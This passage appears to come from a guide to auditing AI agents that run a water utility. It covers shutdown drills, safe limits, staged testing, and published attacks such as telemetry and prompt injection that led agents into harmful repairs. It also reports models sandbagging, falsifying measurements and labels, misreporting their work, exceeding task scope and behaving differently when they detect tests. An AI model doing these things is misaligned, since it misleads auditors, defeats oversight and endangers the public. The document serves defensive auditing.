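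A shutdown therefore has to work without the agent's cooperation. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate told an event on 2 December that organisations often cannot disable a compromised agent quickly, according to MeriTalk. (His company is developing an automated kill switch.) The auditor can measure the utility's speed by running a drill and timing each step. The times below are invented.

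| Step | How the auditor knows it is complete | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The gateway refuses a new request from the agent | 1 minute |
| Stop running tasks | No sub-agent is active and no schedule is waiting in the gateway | 4 minutes |
| Return to conventional control | The controllers follow a fixed schedule, and all pumps and valves have reached their new settings | 10 minutes |
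| Run a pump by hand | A crew starts and stops it on site without the network | 50 minutes |

The second step, withdrawing the instructions the agent has already given, is easy to forget. If the agent has told pumps 4 to 9 to run at 80% until 6 a.m., they will keep doing so after its credentials stop working. Staff have to withdraw that schedule and know which one replaces it. A fixed schedule from three years ago may not supply a housing estate that has opened since, so the auditor should compare the replacement with recent peak demand.

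CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for going back to systems without AI. For example, the utility might return to the fixed schedule whenever the agent's demand forecast has been more than 20% wrong for three hours. The auditor can then search the log for times when the forecast crossed that threshold and check whether the utility switched.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so manual control needs a separate drill. The auditor should ask the staff on duty to run the pumps by hand, not the engineer who installed them. Staffing also limits how many pumps can run this way. If each crew can run four pumps and three crews are on call at night, the utility can run 12 of its 40 pumps. The auditor then has to check whether 12 pumps can supply the hospital and the fire service.

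A drill can cause an outage, so the utility should practise in a test environment first, then at one pumping station at a quiet time of day, with engineers ready to restore the earlier settings.

### Safe operating limits and the Simplex design

Some hazards develop too quickly for people to stop, or go unnoticed until it is too late. Safe operating limits guard against these hazards. They are bounds on the physical process, enforced by simple equipment that does not depend on the AI. One way to enforce them is the Simplex design. A complex controller, here the AI agent, normally runs the process. Engineers also install a much simpler controller and verify that it keeps the process safe. A switch monitors the process and hands control to the simpler controller when the process nears a limit.

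The switch has to act early enough. Suppose one of the utility's tanks overflows at 5.0 metres, the water rises by at most 0.02 metres a minute, and the simple controller needs 10 minutes to stop the inflow. (A large valve has to close slowly, because closing it suddenly would send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes.) The highest safe switching level is

h_switch = h_overflow − (fastest rise × takeover time) = 5.0 − (0.02 × 10) = 4.8 metres

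The water can rise by up to 0.2 metres during the takeover, so the switch must happen at 4.8 metres or lower. The limit should be lower still to allow for error. For instance, if the level sensor can be wrong by 0.05 metres, the limit becomes 4.75 metres.

The auditor can check each number. If the tank has a surface area of 1,000 square metres and the pumps can deliver at most 20 cubic metres a minute, the level cannot rise faster than 0.02 metres a minute, even if no water leaves. The auditor can get the takeover time from a drill. If the valve took 15 minutes to close, the switch would have to act at 4.7 metres. To test the whole arrangement safely, the auditor can have engineers set a temporary limit of 4.0 metres and fill the tank at full speed. The water should peak no higher than 4.2 metres.

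None of these checks requires anyone to understand the AI. The agent might misread a forecast, follow an attacker's instructions or have a plan nobody can work out, but it cannot make the pumps exceed their physical capacity. Auditors can rely on these checks only if the agent cannot change the switch, the simple controller or the sensor. The path through the patch server, described earlier, could have let it reprogram the controllers, so the auditor has to check that no such path remains.

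The switch also needs a rule for giving control back to the agent. If the agent regained control at 4.79 metres, it might immediately refill the tank, and control would pass back and forth all night. The utility could require the level to fall to 4.5 metres and a supervisor to agree first.

### Where the limits fail

A limit needs something simple to measure, such as the water level in a tank. No gauge shows whether an email reveals the plant's weak points or whether a change to a contract is fraudulent. Many hazards on a company network are hard to measure this way, so the auditor has to rely more on permissions, monitoring and approval there. Waterworks have such hazards too, for example a contaminant that no installed sensor can detect.

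Sensors can also be wrong. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too low, the switch will act at a true level of 5.1 metres, after the tank has started to overflow. If the reading is stuck at 4.2 metres, the switch will never act. A second device of a different type helps, such as a float that mechanically cuts the power to the pumps. The second device should not send its signal through the same network equipment as the first, or one fault or attacker could disable both. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, which at the utility could mean going to look at the tank.

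The hardest cases are systems that are dangerous to stop. When protective equipment disconnects a power line, the line's load moves to other lines, which may then overload. A data centre can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. If a water utility stops all its pumps, the pressure may fall so far that dirty groundwater enters through leaks. Here the simple controller has to keep the process running, which makes the controller more complicated and harder to verify.

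An automatic shutdown after a false alarm could then cause the harm it was meant to prevent. MeriTalk reports that operators of critical systems could keep human oversight to avoid needless shutdowns. But involving a person adds minutes to the takeover time, and in the tank example each extra minute lowers the switching level by 0.02 metres. The auditor should check that the utility included those minutes in its calculation.

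### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Engineers can set limits only for hazards they have thought of. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security version, STPA-Sec, to find more of them. They argue that the risks of agent systems often come from interactions between parts, which checking each part alone would miss.

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury or a town without water, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant and what information comes back. For every command in the diagram, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table lists these for the agent's command to run pump 7.

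| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | Pump 7 stays off while a reservoir falls towards two metres | A simple controller starts the pump at a set level |
| The agent gives it when it causes harm | Pump 7 starts while a crew is repairing it | The crew locks the pump's power switch in the off position |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Pump 7 starts before its outlet valve opens | The controller refuses to start the pump until the valve is open |
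| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Pump 7 keeps filling a tank that is nearly full | The switch to the simple controller at 4.8 metres |

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. For the second row, suppose two maintenance tickets exist for pump 7. The agent closes one as a duplicate, but only that one shows that a crew is on site. When demand rises an hour later, the agent finds no open repair on pump 7 and starts it. Both actions were within the agent's permissions, and the pump, gateway and ticketing service all worked correctly, so an auditor who tested each component separately would have found nothing wrong.

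The team did not need to know how the model makes decisions, only which commands it can give and what information it receives. But a team that left the ticketing service out of its diagram would have missed the danger to the crew. The auditor should compare the diagram with the inventory and the permission graph, and ask the repair crews what is missing.

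## Testing how the AI component behaves

Safe operating limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but the utility also needs to know how often the agent will reach them. It finds out by testing the agent in stages, each more like the real plant than the last. The auditor reads the results, repeats a sample of the tests and checks that the agent met the conditions for each stage before it moved to the next.

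### From simulation to wider use

CISA and its partners tell operators to test the AI first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware. They say the AI should reach the live plant only after "sufficient testing", but they do not say how much is sufficient. The conditions in the table are invented for the utility.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for moving on |
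|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad schedules, broken rules, poor responses to droughts and burst mains | No harmful schedule in 3,000 varied situations |
| Test rig with real controllers | Late, lost or misread commands | Two weeks without a lost command, and a safe response to every planted fault |
| Limited live use | Faulty sensors, unusual demand, misunderstandings with staff | Three months at one pumping station within the safe limits, and a successful shutdown drill |
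| Wider use | Conflicts between stations, seasonal problems, rare events | None; the utility adds stations one at a time and goes back a stage if results get worse |

Simulation is fast. If the agent takes two seconds per decision, one copy needs about five and a half hours to simulate a day's 10,000 actions. With 100 copies running at once, the utility can simulate more than a year of operation every day. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest varying the agent's tools, its level of autonomy and the presence of other agents, since each can change its behaviour.

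The auditor can check the simulator's accuracy by feeding in last year's real demand and pump settings and comparing the predicted reservoir levels with the recorded levels. If the predictions are half a metre off on hot days, the agent's good results for those days in the simulator are little evidence that it would perform well on the real system.

On a test rig, engineers connect real pump controllers to a computer that imitates the pumps and pipes. They might find that a controller ignores a command that arrives too soon after the previous one. A simulation would show this only if someone already knew about it and had included it. But real controllers run in real time, so two weeks on the rig cover only two weeks of operation. CISA and its partners note that software copies of controllers can speed up tests that don't need to model physical effects.

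In live use, the agent can first propose schedules that nobody carries out, so that staff can compare them with their own. It can then run one station where staff can easily take over. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce them. The auditor should therefore look for a written rule on when to return the agent to an earlier stage, since three months without problems from March to May, for example, are little evidence of how it will handle demand in August.

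### Attacks the tests have to include

An attacker can influence an AI component through the text it reads, the data it was trained on, or the readings it receives about the plant, so the auditor needs tests for all three.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, such as an email or a maintenance ticket. The model receives this data as text alongside the operator's instructions and may follow instructions from either. Eykholt and colleagues, who broke into the bug-fixing assistant described earlier, used formatting to make instructions in a bug report invisible on screen. A developer would see a report that looked harmless and start the assistant, so human approval gave little protection. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report.

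Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Someone with access to the utility's historian could alter old readings so that a forecasting model learns to expect too little demand on hot evenings. The model would pass most tests because it would be wrong only on those evenings. The auditor should ask who could change the training data and compare a sample of it with records kept elsewhere, such as meter readings used for billing. Retraining on recent plant data keeps a model accurate but also gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

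Similar attacks can target an agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites. A test that resets the agent's memory after every run would miss this attack.

An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions, by falsifying sensor data. If a nearly empty reservoir is made to look full, an agent that works perfectly may stop the pumps that fill it. On the rig, the auditor can feed the agent readings that freeze, jump or drift slowly, and check whether it detects contradictions between them. For example, if 20 cubic metres a minute flow into a reservoir of 1,000 square metres and 15 flow out, the level should rise by 0.3 metres an hour. If the sensor shows it falling, at least one reading is wrong.

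A model may be more vulnerable to false data than to an open command. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1% of 3,000 attacks hidden in industrial documents succeeded. On predictive maintenance tasks, attacks using falsified data succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 58% for attempts to override the model's instructions.

### An attack on agents that manage computer systems

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that investigate faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. These agents rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system produces about itself. The attacker had no special access and knew nothing about the system's inner workings. The attacker sent faulty requests to the system's public interface, causing errors, and the system recorded some of the attacker's text in its telemetry. This text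 contained a false explanation of the errors and recommended a harmful repair.

The researchers combined three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service) with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, such as going back to a software version with a known weakness. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. A separate AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

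The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing to reviewers by adding correct details about the system that were not in the attacker's text, such as the exact version of a program. The hotel service was the hardest target, at 82%, partly because the attacker's text could enter only through recorded web addresses, which garbled it.

Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, so the 90% figure may not apply to current agents. The tailored attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Ten standard prompt injection texts from public sources never worked, even on the combination that was easiest to attack, and the agent often identified them as malicious, so an auditor who tried only those texts would have passed it. The tailored attacks also got past three existing tools for detecting prompt injection.

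The researchers then built AIOpsShield, a defence that cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry has a regular structure, and agents rarely need the parts that outsiders write. Pasquini and colleagues report that the defence blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. However, they tested it against their own attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way around it. Removing text would also not protect the utility from a false water level reading, because a false number looks just like a true one.

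Other defences have been less effective. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a language model helped security staff read logs that contained planted text. The strongest defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. *LogJack* (2026) tested similar attacks on agents that debug cloud systems, and one commercial filter caught 1 of 32. It recommends restricting what a deceived agent can do. For example, an agent that can only read logs cannot change the system, even if planted text deceives it. The auditor should therefore also assume that an attack has succeeded and test whether the gateway stops the resulting command.

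### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent passes every test. The auditor then needs to know how high its failure rate could still be. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

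p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan tests of agents that operate computer networks. Showing that such an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without any damage.

The table applies the rule to the utility, counting each of the agent's actions as one run.

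| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

The 3,000 clean simulations in the utility's first condition are therefore still consistent with ten harmful schedules a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test cannot show it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any feasible number of independent tests, some failure rates are so low that a clean result is uninformative, however varied the prompts are.

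Eleven million runs equal three years of the agent's work, but the 100 simulated copies could finish them in under three days. The result would then depend on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the schedules recognises a harmful one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment itself became more important.

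The auditor also needs to see every run, including those before the series with no failures. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs in a row. If the utility starts again after each failed series without fixing anything, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a more careful rule for when to stop testing. After each test, the tester calculates an upper bound on the chance of encountering a kind of failure that the tests have not yet revealed. Testing ends once this bound falls below a limit set in advance, and the guarantee accounts for checking the bound repeatedly.

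### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because some flight systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The average wait for a single failure would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

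Testers usually repair the faults they find, and they can use the trend in failures to predict when the software will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

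Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing. The system has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. If the utility's agent has run for six months without failing, this observer should give it a 50% chance of failing in the next six.

The utility's problem is less extreme because it does not need an airliner's reliability. But it might reasonably want less than one burst main in ten years, and under the rule of three, showing this would take 30 years of operation without a burst. It therefore needs other evidence, for which there are three main candidates.

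Past experience is one source of evidence. If a developer's last eight products all met the requirement, and the auditor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it too. They consider this optimistic because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way, which is a serious concern with a newly trained model. Past experience also has to be very strong evidence to make up for short tests. To conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a system will probably run for a million without failing, an observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

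Simpler designs help more, especially if a separate device handles safety. In 1993, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more protection had to add separate mechanisms. The utility can use the same approach. Suppose its agent submits at most ten dangerous schedules a day, and the switch to the simple controller fails at most once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the result is

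10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 dangerous events a day

or about one every 2.7 years. That still falls short of one in ten years, but it is far better than ten a day. Showing that the switch is this reliable takes 30,000 clean tests, and a rig with a simulated tank could run them in about three and a half days at ten seconds each. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. At the utility, one false level reading could mislead both the agent and the switch, which is another reason to install a second sensor of a different type.

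Engineers can also prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, for instance that the gateway never passes on a speed above a pump's rated speed. The proof covers every possible command, including ones no tester would try. But it may contain a mistake, and it applies to a description of the plant rather than the plant itself. If someone entered too high a rated speed for pump 7, the proof would still be valid, but the pump could run too fast. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the tools for such proofs had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A similar proof for the whole agent would need an exact definition of a good schedule in every situation, which the utility doesn't have.

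### The assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. If the utility runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, the 3,000 runs may provide little more information than 30 different runs would, and 30 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%. Published results can be misleading in the same way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined safety results from AI developers. OpenAI had counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic had counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Neither count can simply be used as n in the formula, and a reported failure rate of 0% is even less informative when the number of runs is missing.

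It is hard to judge how closely the tests resemble real use. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that existing tests of agents capture real conditions only partly and that small changes in wording can affect the results. The auditor can compare the test situations with the plant's records to find which kinds of day are missing. For example, if the tests include no day above 35 degrees, the bound does not cover a heatwave.

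The rule of three also assumes that nobody chooses the inputs to cause a failure. Pasquini and colleagues ran their ten standard attack texts three times each, and none succeeded. By the rule, about 30 such runs would put the failure rate below roughly 10%, yet the tailored attacks succeeded in 90% of trials. Similarly, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly generated attacks succeeded more often than an existing set, at 45% versus 0% against one model and 25% versus 5% against another, although the tasks also differed. The auditor should therefore report the results of attacks separately and give the testers enough time and information to design attacks for the system being audited.

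The bound applies only to the version the utility tested. If the developer updates the model, or the utility changes the agent's instructions or tools, the utility has to repeat at least some of the runs. The auditor should state these assumptions next to the result, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) does when it recalculates the risk from a published evaluation.

Finally, the bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in operation. Engineers can usually assume this of a valve, but a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

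## When the audited system can influence its own evaluation

A test result is useful only if the AI system behaves the same way in operation. That is uncertain when the system has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, because it can then behave differently in each. The system can also affect its evaluation through the evidence it supplies, such as reports on its own work, and by influencing the people or programs that judge it. Training alone can produce all three behaviors, without any aim to mislead.

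| Route | Example at the utility | How training alone can cause it | Form that requires intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently in tests | The agent respects every pump limit on the test rig but not in the plant | Training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests | Behaving well, or badly, in order to get a particular result |
| Supplying the evidence | The agent reports that it checked a sensor, but it did not | Training rewarded reports that looked complete | Falsifying a reading to avoid a bad finding |
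| Affecting the judge | A supervisor approves a poor schedule because the agent's explanation sounds convincing | Training rewarded answers that people liked | Disabling a monitor to avoid detection |

Intent here means that the model produces a false result in order to achieve something, such as keeping its access. An auditor often can't tell whether the model had such intent, and an undeserved pass is equally misleading either way. Intent matters more when the auditor chooses a remedy. If an agent is merely more careful with artificial-looking prompts, it will probably show its usual behaviour once the prompts look natural, but an agent that is trying to pass may look for other signs of a test.

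### Volkswagen's emissions software

People have deliberately built machines that behave differently when they are being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

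By 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The readings were far higher than those from the laboratory tests. The researchers did not need to read the software or suspect anyone of cheating.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that made its cars run cleaner in tests, so investigators could look for the code, read emails and question the people responsible. A trained model may have no such rule or author. Its developer may have wanted it to behave consistently but trained it on examples that made it more careful in tests. An auditor can still compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the plant. The same kind of comparison exposed Volkswagen, and it does not depend on finding an author.

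### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

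The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots, which is a concern for anyone who audits agents. The models were asked directly whether they were being tested, so the experiment shows what they could recognise when prompted, not how often they would consider the question during ordinary work.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion weights. They argue that this awareness follows a power law, which means each doubling in size multiplies it by about the same factor. But they tested only one or two sizes from some model families.

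Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with up to six sizes from one family, and found no general law linking a model's size to its awareness of being tested. Manek used 203 pairs of prompts to find a pattern in each model's internal numbers that separates tests from real use, then measured how well the pattern sorted 400 new examples. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the AUC rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion weights, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell with every increase in size, from 0.76 to 0.59. An auditor therefore can't estimate an agent's awareness of being tested from the size of its model.

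Manek also asked the same models whether each example was a test. Most answered less accurately than their internal numbers would have allowed. One small Llama model had the clearest internal pattern, with an AUC of 0.87, but only 51% of its usable answers were correct. An auditor who asks an agent whether it recognises a test may get a falsely reassuring answer. However, a model may not use a pattern that a researcher finds in its internal numbers.

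### What developers and outside testers report

The leading models are much larger than these, and most of what the public knows about them comes from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the setting that allows the most reasoning. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developer intended.

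Apollo had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026), it found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model's outputs included so many remarks about being in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for the same reason. The company said it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

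The rates do not rise with every new model. Forkast reports that Apollo found spoken awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 43% and 27.7%, also show how much the result depends on the version, settings and mix of tests. But the newest models are at the high end. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

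Anthropic also looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. An AI investigator with access to readings of the model's internal numbers reviews each test transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card does not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor cannot tell in which direction to adjust the test results.

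### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic published more evidence of this kind about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to artificial or suspicious situations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of testing explained only part of its good results.

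Anthropic doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone. It suggested that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo, which had also tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an improper shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative,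 and it comes from one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest effect in earlier work.

Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour much. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by the model's internal numbers. It found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore check whether a model behaves consistently, rather than whether it can recognise tests. Likewise, under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

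Models also mistake real use for tests. Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily tasks are tests, and it recognises 80% of them but also mistakes 20% of the real tasks for tests. It would label 80 tests and 1,980 real tasks as tests, so only about 4% of those labels would be correct. These mistakes do little harm if suspicion makes the agent more careful, but they are dangerous if it thinks its actions in a simulation don't matter. At the utility, the agent might start a pump while a crew is working on it because it has concluded that neither the pump nor the crew is real.

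The UK AI Security Institute met this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra attacked targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, sometimes because it had noticed a real inaccuracy. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, so evaluation awareness can cast doubt on a failed test as well as a passed one. But the institute notes that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their assigned tasks.

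### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this in 2025, in scenarios where a good score would have led to the removal of abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. Strongly worded goals in its instructions made deceptive behaviour more likely, so the operator's wording can contribute to the problem.

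According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report also considers that a model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because a person told it to. An operator or supplier with something to hide could tell the agent to score poorly, so an auditor should check its standing instructions before testing it.

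Low scores create a risk when the utility treats them as a safeguard. Suppose the agent fails 19 of 20 attempts to write a program for a pump controller, so the utility puts off separating the patch server from the controllers. If the agent was sandbagging, the utility has relied on a protection that does not exist. The auditor should recommend separating them whatever the score.

Uneven results can be a sign of sandbagging, such as when an agent solves hard programming tasks but fails easier ones that mention pump controllers. A real lack of skill can produce the same pattern. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects sandbagging because outside groups got conflicting results when they tested the new model's knowledge of biology, but the groups used different tests, which could also explain the conflict. Monitoring doesn't settle the question either, because in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra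 appeared able to underperform on request without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

### What a pass is worth

The effect on an audit is easiest to see with 1,000 utilities. Suppose 10% of their agents have a serious defect, and a test catches such a defect 90% of the time. Also suppose that sound agents always pass. Of the 100 defective agents, 10 pass, together with all 900 sound ones. The chance that an agent has the defect after it passes is

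10 / (10 + 900) = 1.1%

Now suppose that a defective agent recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. Of the 100 defective agents, 80 pass for this reason. The test catches 18 of the other 20 and misses 2, so 82 pass in total, and the chance becomes

82 / (82 + 900) = 8.4%

Before the test, the chance was 10%, so the auditor has learned very little. The general formula is

P(defect | pass) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p), where m = r + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

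Here p is the chance of a defect before the test, r is how often a defective agent recognises the test and behaves well, and c is how often the test catches a defect otherwise. The table keeps p at 10% and c at 90%.

| How often a defective agent recognises the test and behaves well | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 8.4% |
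| Always | 10% |

Even a recognition rate of 10% nearly doubles the remaining risk. But auditors can't simply take r from a system card. Apollo's 50.6% is the share of samples in which Astra mentioned a test, whereas r is the share in which a defective agent would hide its defect. The two could differ greatly in either direction, since an agent may mention a test and behave as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

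Repeating the test may not help much. If the same 80 agents recognise the test every time, five passes in a row lower the chance only to 8.2%. If recognition instead varied independently between tests, five passes would lower it to 4.0%. Five different kinds of test are therefore likely to be more useful than five repeats of one.

A weak check that the agent can't recognise can be more useful than a strong check that it can recognise. Suppose the auditor also reviews records from live use, and this review catches only half of the 82 defective agents that passed the test. The other 41 would pass both checks, and the chance that an agent passing both is defective would fall to 4.4%.

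### When the system supplies the evidence

An agent that behaves consistently can still report its actions inaccurately. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. At a waterworks, an agent could similarly report a normal chlorine level when the sensor shows a high one.

Apollo later gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. When the instructions explained the harm that wrong labels would cause, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. It would take the utility little effort to explain in the agent's instructions why accurate pump records matter.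 This result calls for the same caution as the rest of Apollo's testing, since the model may have recognised the task as a test.

Many misleading reports probably arise only because the system is trying to finish its task. OpenAI tested how often its models misrepresent their work on programming tasks, for instance by reporting checks they never ran, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was four times that of GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, the company says its newer GPT-6.2 models are more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent that does this might report that it carried out the night's schedule without mentioning that pump 12 never started.

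The auditor already has to check the agent's written reasoning against other evidence, and that reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often.

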